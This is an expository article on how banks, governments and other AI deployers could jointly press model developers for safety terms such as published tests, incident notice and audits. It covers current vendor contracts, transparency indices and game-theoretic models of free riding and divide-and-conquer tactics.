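# Collective action by AI deployers to secure shared safety terms from model developers

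## What deployers buy, and which safety terms they could ask for together

Collective action by AI deployers is a joint effort by companies and public bodies that use AI models to win better safety terms from the firms that make them. A *developer* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a city government, that uses such a model in its own work or products. Deployers mostly accept the developer's standard contract. Many of them would gain if developers had to test models in agreed ways and disclose the results. But insisting on this takes money and time, and it may delay access to a model that competitors already use, so each deployer may prefer to leave it to others. Economists call this a collective action problem, and much of the evidence on how buyers cope with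 it comes from markets unrelated to AI.

*Shared safety terms* are contract terms on testing, disclosure, incident notice or audit that several deployers jointly ask of developers. The terms worth asking for depend on what a deployer buys and from whom.

### From developer to deployer

A bank that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about cards and payments can get one most directly by contracting with the developer. FF News reports that the digital bank Revolut works directly with OpenAI, with customer support among the uses. Under such a contract, the bank never holds the model. Its software sends each question to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives the model's answer the same way.

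A bank that already rents computing from a cloud company can often buy access to a model through that company instead of directly from the developer. The bank then has to deal with the cloud company as well, but the developer's rules still apply. For example, Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who use its Claude models through Google's cloud ban reverse engineering and building a competing product.

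The bank could instead buy from an *integrator*, a vendor that builds products on a developer's model and sells them to deployers. BRYTER, a software company in Frankfurt, sells BEAMON AI, which can run on Claude. BRYTER's draft *Addendum to the Data Processing Addendum* (2026) sets extra data protection terms for customers who use Claude inside that product. Only BRYTER and its customer are parties to it. If the customer also wanted a promise from Anthropic about testing, BRYTER would normally have to obtain it and pass it on.

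Companies further down this chain have less information about the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring system that uses a bought model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Several members of the research team work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that builds such a system must show that the system meets the legal requirements, but the developer of the underlying model holds much of the evidence. Punzi and colleagues found that the builder may be unable to collect that evidence, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system at all. They treat the case as a stress test because the builder cannot fully inspect the workings of the bought models on which the system depends.

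Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, notes that API access was the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025. Buyers who cannot see how a developer trained a model judge it by its observed performance and the developer's documentation, so they rely more on tests during integration and on monitoring afterwards. Every bank with a customer assistant does much of this testing and monitoring separately, on the same few models.

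### Terms that one buyer can keep and terms that benefit all

Some contract terms are private clauses, meaning they help only the buyer that has them. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, approved a federal version of OpenAI's services agreement in April 2026. If OpenAI discontinues a service, a customer under that version gets back the unused part of its fee. An earlier federal version went further in one respect, because material changes that OpenAI later made to its policies bound the customer only if the customer agreed. A bank on the ordinary contract does not benefit from either term.

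By contrast, if a developer publishes how often its model reveals personal data under attack, every deployer can read the figure, including those that never asked for it. Economists call this a public good, because one deployer's use of the figure leaves it just as available to others, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Suppose the published figure would save each of 100 banks €20,000 in testing, and getting the developer to publish it would cost €200,000 in legal fees and delay. The banks together would save €2 million, but no single bank has a reason to spend €200,000 to save €20,000. A bank that waits for another to pay, then benefits from the term without sharing the cost, is *free riding*.

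Most of the terms that deployers might seek come in both forms.

| Term | Form that one buyer can enjoy alone | Form that benefits all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Test results before release | Confidential report to the customer | Published report, with methods |
| Access for outside evaluators | A tester who reports only to the customer | Legal protection for independent researchers who publish |
| Notice of model changes | Longer notice, or continued access to an old version | Public changelog and retirement dates |
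| Notice of incidents | Warning of a leak of the customer's own data | Warning of a flaw in the model |
| Documentation | Answers about the customer's own set-up | Public account of training data, limits and known risks |
| Audit rights | Inspection with confidential results | Inspection with published results |

The columns overlap more than the table suggests. A developer sells the same model to thousands of customers, so if one customer's confidential test leads the developer to repair a fault, all of them get the repaired model. Customers of rival developers can benefit too. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems. They propose a standard flaw report and a central office that would send each report to every affected company, because researchers who find a flaw today often tell only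 one developer or nobody.

A developer can share test results with a hundred buyers as easily as with one, but a secrecy clause keeps them private. A group of deployers therefore has to settle the form of a term as well as its subject. If the group asks for "audit rights" and gets a hundred confidential audits, it gains something, but at about a hundred times the necessary cost. A *pooled audit*, one inspection that several customers carry out or pay for together, falls between private and shared, because the members share the result and outsiders may not see it.

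### What the standard contracts contain

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* of November 2026 and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, both companies supply the service "as is", make customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose, and in most cases limit their own liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI does warrant that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation, which gives the documentation some contractual weight. Neither contract has a clause on the results of pre-release safety tests. OpenAI's January 2026 edition keeps the liability cap and the customer's right to leave if the service is reduced, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

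The contracts restrict the kind of outside evaluation that a safety-minded buyer would want. Both developers forbid reverse engineering, and OpenAI also forbids customers to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", which is roughly what testers do to find out whether those measures work. Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of such clauses can deter people from looking for flaws. They propose a safe harbour, in which the developer commits not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules.

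Customers have little contractual protection against changes to the model. OpenAI must notify them only if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and a customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that left the functions intact but made the model easier to manipulate would arguably not count. Anthropic's main terms have no clause on model changes. Anthropic can change the terms themselves by posting the changes 30 days in advance, and it emails customers when it does.

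Developers give more notice in practice than their contracts require. OpenAI's policy is to announce model retirements by email and in its public documentation, and on June 2, 2026 it gave notice that one image model would shut down on December 1. It also keeps a public changelog, which showed in October that the name "chat-latest" now pointed to a newer model. These notices benefit every buyer, but OpenAI gives them as a matter of policy and has not promised them to any buyer. They are also not always clear. In a forum post, *Clarification needed*, a deployer with a dated version of GPT-5 mini in production asked whether the shutdown set for December 10, 2026 covered only that version or the whole model family.

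Both companies promise to report only one kind of incident. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) requires the company to notify a customer within 48 hours of learning of a security breach that affects the customer's personal data. OpenAI (2025) promises similar notice "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. If a fault in the model led the bank's assistant to give customers dangerous financial advice, and no data leaked, neither clause would apply. Public databases fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, Help Net Security reports, but it can include only incidents that somebody has made public.

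Customers' audit rights also concern data protection. A customer of Anthropic may inspect the relevant controls at its own expense, normally no more than once a year, and may use the findings only to satisfy its regulators or to confirm Anthropic's compliance with the addendum. OpenAI allows one inspection a year, also at the customer's expense, and treats the results as its own confidential information. Ten banks could therefore each pay for an inspection and find the same fault, but none could freely share its report with other banks. Both developers will also supply independent auditors' reports on their security, but these cover matters like access controls and encryption, not whether the model behaves safely.

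A few clauses affect collective action itself. Neither OpenAI nor its customer may make a public statement about their relationship or agreement without written permission, which would complicate an open campaign by existing customers. Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action over the terms. In the federal version of OpenAI's agreement, a very large buyer has so far obtained refunds, ordinary government dispute procedures in place of arbitration, and an exemption from indemnifying OpenAI, all of which are private clauses. The provisions on model updates and security reports are nearly the same as in the standard text, and the agreement still has no provision on safety tests.

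### What developers publish without a contract

A buyer without a contractual right to information may still find it in public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of the 23 companies its team contacted on how much they disclose. It gave one point for adequate disclosure on each of 100 indicators, which cover the resources used to build a developer's main model, the model itself and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the team collected public information with some help from AI agents and checked it by hand.

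The average score was just under 41 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The drop from 2024 may partly reflect changes that Wan and colleagues made to the indicators, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also points out. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing and energy used for its model in 2024 but not a year later. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort put into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models behind the scores, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude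 4, which newer models have since replaced.

The details are more useful than the average for the terms in the table. Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many test results but often disclose too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. They also found that only some developers let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because overlap can inflate scores.

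The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earn about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing and other inputs, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Their customers may demand these disclosures, or firms with less famous models may use openness as a selling point, but four companies are too few to tell. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how far each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives. The wide spread in scores fits that explanation and suggests that buyers have not yet pressed for disclosure with much effect.

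### Alternatives and the cost of leaving

How hard buyers can press a developer depends on their alternatives, which are few among the most capable models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on a widely used combined benchmark in September 2026 were closed, meaning that customers can reach them only through a service. The next four were *open-weight*, meaning that anyone may download the trained model and run it on hardware of their choice. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months on average. Mozilla's estimate, based on how long a task each model can complete, is 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has a stake in the answer, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

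Four months matters much more to some deployers than to others. In Mozilla's comparison, closed models did better on tasks that would take a person eight to twelve hours, but either kind of model was adequate for shorter ones. A bank's customer assistant answers questions that a clerk could handle in minutes, so the bank could realistically use an open model instead. An open model would be a weaker substitute for a software company that runs agents on day-long programming jobs. If both companies joined a group, they would have very different reasons to hold out.

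Moving to an open-weight model also supplies some of the missing terms. No developer can withdraw a version that the bank runs itself, and the bank can let any evaluator examine the model, within the terms of the licence. But it does not solve the documentation problem. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data, and three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 on the index that Wan and colleagues compiled.

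Switching models also takes work. A deployer has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and often get new approval from its own compliance staff. It may also owe money under its contract. A customer that has committed to a minimum spend with OpenAI and leaves early, other than for OpenAI's breach, owes the unpaid remainder at once, whereas Anthropic's standard terms let a customer leave at any time. But staying with a developer can also mean changing models. In a 2026 *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI told customers that it would withdraw a set of older models over three to six months, so anyone who relied on one had to test a replacement anyway. Switching to another developer adds the least extra work at such a time, so a model's retirement is a good time for deployers to bargain.

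### Three levels of joint action

Deployers who want to act together can bind themselves loosely or tightly.

The loosest form is *common questions*. Members agree on one questionnaire, and each sends it to its vendors and decides for itself what to buy. The GovAI Coalition of US state and local governments uses a 23-question version, which Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. This approach takes members little effort, and a vendor can write one set of answers for all of them. But a vendor that answers vaguely faces no consequences unless individual buyers go elsewhere.

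In *joint negotiation*, members appoint someone to negotiate a single set of terms for all of them. They have to pay the negotiator and agree beforehand on what they want, which is harder than agreeing on what questions to ask. The developer gets one negotiation instead of many, and perhaps a larger sale. The negotiator can also ask for clauses that only members receive, such as longer notice of model changes. These give outsiders a reason to join, unlike a published test, which outsiders could see anyway. If the talks fail, each member can still buy on the standard terms.

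*Joint refusal* removes that freedom for a time. It is an agreement among buyers not to buy, or not to use, a product until stated terms are met. It directly puts the developer's revenue at risk, and it is the hardest on members, who must do without the model or use a weaker one until the dispute ends. Any member can still sign the developer's standard contract while the others hold out, which economists call *defection*.

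## Why a buyer gains by breaking ranks, and how a seller can divide the group

A buyer that badly wants a safety term can still do best by defecting and buying the model without it. If enough other buyers hold out, the defector gets the term without having given up the model. If too few do, refusing would have cost it money without securing the term. Refusing helps only in the narrow case where the buyer's own choice decides whether the group gets the term. The likelihood of that case depends on the size of the group and on how sure the buyers are that the others will hold out, and a developer can make it less likely.

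### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will not work for a common goal, even if all of them agree on it, unless somebody forces them to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. He was disputing a belief he found across the social sciences, that people with a common interest will act together to advance it because each of them is self-interested.

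His model case is a market with many small sellers. All of them would like a higher price, and they could get one by all producing less. But a single firm that cuts its output has no visible effect on the price, so it just sells less. Every firm therefore keeps expanding, the price falls, and the industry's profit shrinks. A lobbying organisation for the same firms has the same problem. A campaign for a tariff takes money and staff time, but the tariff would help every firm whether or not it paid, and one firm's dues will not decide the result. A bank asked to help pay for a campaign for published safety tests is in much the same position.

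Olson argues that when one member of a large group stops paying, the others have no reason to follow, because nobody notices and their burden hardly rises. A sensible firm therefore has no reason to keep paying for fear that its exit would make the campaign collapse. Olson also doubts that shared conviction can solve the problem. Citizens have patriotism, a common culture and an obvious need for law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions. Deployers that sincerely care about safety are unlikely to be more generous than citizens are.

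Small groups are different because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Olson writes *V* for the gain to the whole group, *F* for the fraction that goes to one member, and *C* for the cost. A member will pay the whole cost alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. In the earlier example, a published figure would save the 100 banks €2 million in total and cost €200,000 to obtain, so a bank would need more than a tenth of the saving to act alone. If the banks are equal, each gets a hundredth and none acts. If one large bank got 15 per cent, or €300,000, it would pay the €200,000 itself, and the other 99 would get the figure for free. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regrets the word's moral overtones.

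Even then the group gets less testing than it should, because the large bank compares the cost of each further test only with its own saving. With 15 per cent of the benefit, it would pay for another test only if the test's value to all the banks together was nearly seven times its cost, so it would turn down a test worth three times its cost.

Olson makes no firm prediction for medium-sized groups. No member would pay for everything alone, but the others would notice if one stopped paying and might stop too, which may or may not be enough to keep it paying. Organising also costs more as a group grows, because there are more members to find, persuade and bargain with, and much of this cost comes before the group has won anything. Large groups that survive usually give their members something outsiders cannot have, which the entry on collective action in the Dictionary of Economics calls a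 selective incentive. Members-only clauses in a jointly negotiated contract are one example.

Olson found a forerunner in the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the project fails if he does not do his part. A thousand neighbours cannot, because each tries to leave the trouble and expense to the others. Unlike the two neighbours, the thousand do not know that their own choices matter.

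### A threshold game

Suppose that *N* buyers want a developer to publish its pre-release tests. The developer concedes if at least *k* of them refuse to buy, where *k* is the *threshold* at which it loses less by conceding than by resisting. If the developer concedes, every buyer gains *b*, whether or not it refused. A buyer that refuses loses *c*, because it has to manage for a while with a weaker model or none. Each buyer would gain more from the concession than it would lose by refusing (*b* > *c*), but no buyer can reach the threshold alone, and all of them choose at the same time.

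| How many other buyers refuse | Result for a buyer that refuses | Result for a buyer that defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | −*c* | 0 |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 |
| *k* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* |

Refusing costs *c* in every row, but it brings in the benefit *b* only in the middle one. There the buyer is *pivotal*, meaning that its own choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. A buyer that looks only to its own result should therefore refuse if

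*b* × (the chance that exactly *k* − 1 others refuse) > *c*.

Suppose the term is worth *b* = 10 to each buyer, refusing costs *c* = 2, and each of the other buyers is as likely to refuse as not. In a group of ten with a threshold of six, a buyer is pivotal if exactly five of the other nine refuse. This happens in 126 of the 512 possible combinations of choices, so the chance is about 0.25. Refusing then brings in about 2.5 on average and costs 2, so the buyer gains slightly by refusing. In a group of 100 with a threshold of 51, the chance that exactly 50 of the other 99 refuse is about 0.08. Refusing brings in only about 0.8 on average and still costs 2, so the buyer does better by defecting, even though the term is worth five times the cost of refusing.

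If each of the other buyers is as likely to refuse as not, and the threshold is just over half, a buyer's chance of being pivotal falls fairly slowly with group size, halving when the group becomes four times as large. But in a large group the chance falls sharply if the others are less likely to refuse. If each refuses with a probability of 40 per cent, the chance drops below 0.01 in the group of 100. It drops to 0.17 in the group of ten, where a buyer then no longer gains by refusing either. A buyer in the group of ten gains by refusing only if each of the others refuses with a probability between about 44 and 67 per cent. Below that range, it expects the group to fail anyway, and above it, it expects the others to succeed without its help. In the group of 100, a buyer does not gain by refusing at any probability.

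Uncertainty causes most of this damage. If a buyer in the large group knew that exactly 50 others would refuse, it would also refuse and gain 8. The game therefore has two kinds of equilibrium (outcomes in which no buyer gains by changing only its own choice).

In one kind of stable outcome, nobody refuses, since a lone refuser would lose 2 for nothing. In the other, exactly *k* buyers refuse. With ten buyers and *k* = 6, the six that refuse end up with 8 each. If one of them defected, the campaign would fail and that buyer would end up with 0. The four that bought the model end up with 10 each and have no reason to join. Having all ten refuse would not be stable, because any one of them could defect, save 2 and still have the term.

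Every buyer would rather have six of the ten refuse than none. But there are 210 ways to choose the six, and each buyer would rather be one of the four who don't refuse. A group can fail for this reason alone, with each member waiting for somebody else to commit.

So far the refusers have always paid *c*, but they may not have to. If six banks announce that they will refuse, and the developer believes them, it concedes at once and no bank spends a day without the model. A threat that works costs nothing to carry out, because nobody has to carry it out. Only buyers whose threat fails then pay *c*, and a buyer should join the threat if

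*b* × (the chance that exactly *k* − 1 others join) > *c* × (the chance that fewer than *k* − 1 do).

At even odds, the chance that too few others join is one half in both groups, so the expected cost of joining falls from 2 to 1. In the group of ten, the expected gain of 2.5 is well above that cost. In the group of 100, the expected gain of 0.8 is still below it, but much closer than before.

The buyers' leverage depends on the developer believing their threat to stop buying. If it expects them to give in after a month, it has good reason to wait. A bank that has already tested an open-weight model for its customer assistant can make a more believable threat than a software company whose agents need the best closed model.

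### Buyers that compete with each other

City governments lose little to each other if one of them has a better model. Banks may lose customers, and this changes the game.

Suppose each bank that keeps the model takes business worth 2.5 from each bank that refuses it. If six of ten banks refuse, each loses the original 2 plus 2.5 to each of four rivals, or 12 in total. The term is worth only 10, so even a pivotal bank would rather defect. If all ten refused, no bank would lose business to a rival, and each would end up with 8. But a single defector could then take 2.5 from each of the other nine, or 22.5 in total, and still get the term.

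Defecting is now the better choice whatever the other banks do, so all ten defect and end up with nothing, although they could have had 8 each. The rivalry has turned their coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Previously the difficulty was reaching a good outcome, which would then have held, but now no good outcome will hold unless something binds the banks to their word. Talking helps much less, since each bank does best by promising to refuse and then buying. The developer can work this out, so it has little reason to fear their threat to refuse.

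Olson distinguishes between *inclusive* and *exclusive* groups. Members of an inclusive group welcome newcomers, because one member's benefit takes nothing from the others. Members of an exclusive group compete for a fixed amount of something, such as sales at a given price. The type of group depends on its goal, so the same firms form an exclusive group when they restrict output to raise the price and an inclusive one when they lobby for lower taxes.

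Banks that want a published test are an inclusive group with respect to the test. But while they are refusing the model, they are more like a cartel facing an outsider that can take its business. Olson concluded that such groups usually need everyone to take part, which gives any potential holdout great bargaining power. He allowed an exception where the holdout's costs rise steeply as it grows. For example, a small bank that could not quickly serve many new customers might stay outside without doing the others much harm.

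### Pledges, large buyers and repeated dealing

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to refuse that binds only once enough other buyers have made it. If the ten buyers' pledge takes effect at six signatures, a buyer that signs with only three others loses nothing, because the pledge lapses. This removes the risk of refusing almost alone, but not the temptation to free ride. If six others have already signed, a buyer that joins them gives up *c* for a term it would have had anyway.

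In the game without business losses, at even odds, a buyer that signs gains an expected 2.0 from the case where it is pivotal and loses an expected 0.5 from the case where its signature is unnecessary. The advantage of joining is therefore about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a plain refusal. In the group of 100, the corresponding figures are 0.64 and 0.84, so the pledge alone is not enough for the large group.

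If the developer also believes the pledge and gives in as soon as it takes effect, nobody pays *c*. Signing can then win the term and never does harm, whatever the size of the group. But small costs still matter. In the group of 100, a fee of 1 for having a lawyer read the pledge would exceed the expected gain of 0.8.

Buyers that compete with each other need more signatures before their pledge binds than other buyers do. In the example with lost business, if six banks were bound and had to carry out the refusal, each would lose 2, even if they won the term. With seven banks, each would gain 0.5, and with ten, each would gain 8. Six refusals may be enough to win the term, but competing banks should not let their pledge bind until eight or nine have signed.

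Requiring every deployer to sign prevents free riding, but it also lets any one of them block the agreement. A critic put a similar idea to Olson: a group could hold a vote and go without the common good unless its members pledged, unanimously or nearly so, to contribute. Olson replied that if every pledge is necessary, any member can demand concessions from the others in return for signing. Since all of them can try this, he thought the group was unlikely to get anything. His reply has less force if the pledge has a fixed deadline and allows no side payments. Even then, among 100 deployers, at least one will probably not want the term at all, and a single refusal would defeat it. Requiring somewhat less than full membership avoids this but allows some free riding.

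Concentration among buyers has a similar effect to shrinking the group. A developer cares more about lost sales than about the number of customers lost, so the threshold is often better expressed as a share of sales. Suppose a developer would concede rather than lose 51 per cent of its sales to banks. If 100 banks buy equal amounts, 51 of them must refuse. If one bank accounts for 30 per cent of sales and two others for 15 per cent each, those three are enough, and each knows that the other two cannot succeed without it. Three banks can also reach agreement in a few meetings. The smaller banks will free ride on them, as Olson would expect, but the developer still accepts the term.

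Repeated dealing also helps hold the group together. Contracts come up for renewal and new models raise new safety questions, so a buyer that defects today may need the others' help next year. Suppose the ten rival banks all refuse in every round until one defects, and none refuses after that. A defector gets 32.5 in the round when it defects and nothing later, while a loyal bank gets 8 in every round. A bank does better by staying loyal if it values a gain in the next round at roughly three quarters or more of the same gain now. Without the business losses, a defector gets 10 once, compared with 8 per round for a loyal bank, and the threshold falls to one fifth.

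Punishing a defector works only if the other banks find out who defected, and OpenAI's limits on public statements by customers make that harder. Punishment also hurts the loyal banks, which have to give up future terms to inflict it. A bank that signs a long contract with a minimum spend may have no early renewal at which the others could punish it.

### How a developer can divide the buyers

In the threshold game the developer only waits to see how many buyers refuse. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) consider an outsider that would lose from a group's cooperation and tries to stop it. The outsider can disrupt communication within the group, bribe some members or penalise those that cooperate. The paper examines these tactics in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but nobody wants to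 cooperate alone.

Economists have developed the theory of bribes most fully for a different kind of market. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist that asks its customers to promise not to buy from any future rival. Chicago School scholars had argued that this could not be profitable, because customers lose more from a monopoly price than the monopolist gains, so it could never afford to compensate them. *Naked Exclusion* points out that the monopolist may not need to compensate them, because a rival has to reach a certain size to cover its costs.

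With 100 customers and a rival that needs 15 of them, the monopolist has to sign up only 86, leaving the rival at most 14. If each customer expects the others to sign, it expects the rival to stay out whether or not it signs. It therefore loses nothing by signing and will accept a very small payment to do so. If each expects the others to refuse, nobody signs and the rival enters. Both outcomes are equilibria. The exclusion is "naked" because nobody offers a justification for it other than keeping rivals out.

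A safety term is like the rival in this story, since it too depends on a minimum number of buyers holding out. Suppose that ten buyers value a term at 10 each and that six must refuse before the developer concedes. If the developer wins over five of them, only five are left to refuse, and it can keep its standard contract. Assume also that buyers lose nothing by making a threat that works, so they stand to lose only the term.

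If the five buyers hold together, each will want full compensation for giving up the term, and the developer has to pay 50 in total. It therefore concedes if the term would cost it 40, but if the term would cost it 60, it pays the 50 and keeps its old contract. The payment could be cash, a discount, early access to a new model, or a private clause.

The payment of 50 leaves the market as a whole worse off, because the buyers lose a term worth 100 to them that would have cost the developer only 60. The developer can block the term for 50 because it compensates five buyers and gives the other five nothing. If it had to make the same offer to all ten, it would have to pay 100, which it would do only if the term cost it more than the buyers gained. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, find the same in the original setting, where a seller that must treat identical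 customers alike, and faces customers who can coordinate, cannot profitably exclude a rival. A group of deployers might therefore benefit from asking that any discount offered to one member go to all of them.

A developer can divide buyers much more cheaply when they don't act together. It can offer all ten a very small discount at the same time, and each will accept if it expects the others to.

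The developer does not have to rely on such pessimism if it can approach the buyers one after another. Suppose the developer that would lose 40 from the term still needs three signatures and has only three buyers left to ask. Each buyer can save the term by refusing, so each wants 10, and the developer pays 30, which is less than 40. If it has four buyers left instead, the next buyer knows that the developer would respond to a refusal by paying the other three. Refusing would not save the term, so the buyer signs for nothing. The next two buyers are in the same position, so the developer gets all three signatures without paying anyone.

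| Signatures still needed | Buyers left to ask | What happens if the next buyer refuses | Total the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | The developer concedes | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | The developer pays the other three | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | The developer concedes | It gives up, since paying would cost 40 |
| 4 | 5 | The developer concedes | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | The developer concedes | 20 |
| 5 | 7 to 10 | The developer still gets its signatures | 0 |

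If the developer needs four signatures and has five buyers left, the next buyer can demand 10, because getting the other four to sign would cost as much as granting the term. Once that buyer has signed, the rest sign for nothing. With ten buyers and five signatures to collect, the developer has enough spare buyers that no single refusal can stop it, so it pays nothing, even though it would have conceded to a united group. It can divide the group for nothing whenever the term would cost it more than 10, which is what the term is worth to one buyer.

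In a larger example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist needs 90 signatures from 100 customers. Keeping the rival out earns it 10 per customer and costs each customer 14. Compensating 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But it could afford to compensate 70, and the others would then see that refusing was useless. Since everybody can foresee this, even the first 70 may sign for nothing. The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended the theory in 2000. According to Chen and Zápal's summary, they showed that whenever a seller can exclude a rival with simultaneous offers to identical buyers, it can also do so with offers made in turn, and that it pays nobody if its profit is high enough.

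The result depends on strong assumptions. Every buyer must see what the earlier ones did, understand how much the developer stands to lose, and reason backward through many steps. The developer must also be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Otherwise, as Rasmusen and colleagues note, a buyer whose signature is crucial could demand most of the developer's gain.

Above all, the buyers must be unable to coordinate. Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely to work if customers can talk to each other easily, and they suggest that a seller might use sudden offers with short deadlines to prevent this. A bank that gets a generous offer on Monday, good until Friday, may sign before it has spoken to the others in the group. In the laboratory tests reported in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2014) found that sellers who made offers to one buyer at a time blocked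 rivals more often, but at a substantial cost.

The cost of dividing the group also depends on the form of the term. In the original model, a customer that signs stays tied to the monopolist even if the rival arrives. A bank that signs a developer's standard contract risks less, because it can still read a published test that the other banks secure, so it should be cheaper to win over. If the term were a clause for members only, a bank that defected would lose it, and the developer would have to offer more to divide the group.

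Chen and Zápal add buyers of unequal size. Their most important case is a *veto buyer*, a customer so large that the rival will enter if that customer alone remains free to buy from it. To keep the rival out, the seller would have to sign this buyer and compensate it in full. When the seller's profit per customer is high, it prefers to sign the small buyers without compensating them and let the rival serve the large one. The small buyers then pay the monopoly price even though a cheaper supplier has entered the market.

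If one very large bank could force a developer to concede, small banks would gain if the large bank asked for published tests, but they might well get nothing if it asked for a clause in its own contract. When no single buyer has that power, differences in size give buyers little protection, and large and small customers alike sign without getting anything in return if the seller's profit is high enough.

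It is also uncertain how often sellers exclude rivals in this way. In a reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) acknowledged that the three leading US Supreme Court cases on exclusive contracts do not fit the theory's assumptions, and that such contracts often have legitimate purposes. A developer that gives a large customer a discount may only want that customer's business. But the discount could have the same effect on a group of buyers whatever the motive.

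### When a buyer might insist alone

A buyer of AI may gain from refusing a developer's terms even if the developer never concedes, contrary to what all of these models assume. If a bank's assistant gives customers harmful financial advice, the bank has to answer for it, and the standard contracts mostly limit what it can recover from the developer to a year's fees. A bank may be better off if it can show a court or a regulator that it demanded test results and went elsewhere when it did not get them. It may also win customers who prefer a cautious bank.

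To add this to the threshold game, let *a* be the benefit a buyer gets from refusing, whatever the developer does. The buyer should refuse if *a* plus its expected gain from being pivotal is greater than *c*. In the group of 100 at even odds, the expected gain was 0.8 and *c* was 2, so an *a* of just over 1.2 is enough. If *a* is greater than 2, the buyer should refuse even if it expects everybody else to defect. With 51 such buyers, enough would refuse to make the developer concede without anyone organising them.

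Reputation can also work in the opposite direction. If all the large banks use the same model and it fails, each can say that it did what the others did. A bank that held out and lost customers over concerns that proved unfounded would have to explain itself alone. For such a bank, *a* could be negative.

Liability also gives a buyer more reason to protect itself than to improve the market. A confidential test report may satisfy a bank's regulator as well as a published one, and the developer may grant it more readily because it doesn't have to show everyone else the results. If liability drives most demands, we would expect contracts to contain many private clauses and few public commitments. Current contracts look more like this than like the result of buyers pressing for shared terms. Even the US government has so far obtained only private clauses from OpenAI.

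## What economic models of the AI supply chain predict

In economic models of the AI supply chain, safety is a matter of degree, whereas in the threshold game a developer either grants a safety term or refuses it, and buyers only decide whether to hold out. The developer and its customers can each pay for more safety, and the price of access depends partly on how much safety work the developer has done. These models help to show who does that work, who pays for it, and whether customers who negotiate separately get less safety than they would by buying together.

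### One developer and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to *m* competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, but ten banks with customer assistants fit equally well. The AI model lowers each bank's running costs but also causes accidents, which cost the bank money through fines or a damaged reputation. The developer bears none of the accident costs, so it cares about safety only because banks will pay more for a safer model.

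Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each bank negotiates its access fee with the developer, separately and at the same time as the others.
3. Each bank decides how much safety training to add, which helps only its own assistant.
4. The banks compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of training examples. If the developer's level is *n* and a bank adds *s* examples of its own, the safety level of that bank's assistant is

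*s* + *n*^ρ.

The count *n* starts at 1 to represent the model's safety before any extra training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples transfer to the bank's own task. If ρ is 0.5, then 25 general examples help the bank as much as 5 of its own. Accident costs fall as the safety level rises, quickly at first, then more slowly.

A bank stops adding examples when the next one would cost more than it saves by preventing accidents. Each bank therefore has a target level that doesn't depend on how much the developer has done. If the target is 8 and the developer's work supplies 3, the bank adds 5, but it adds nothing if the developer's work supplies 8 or more.

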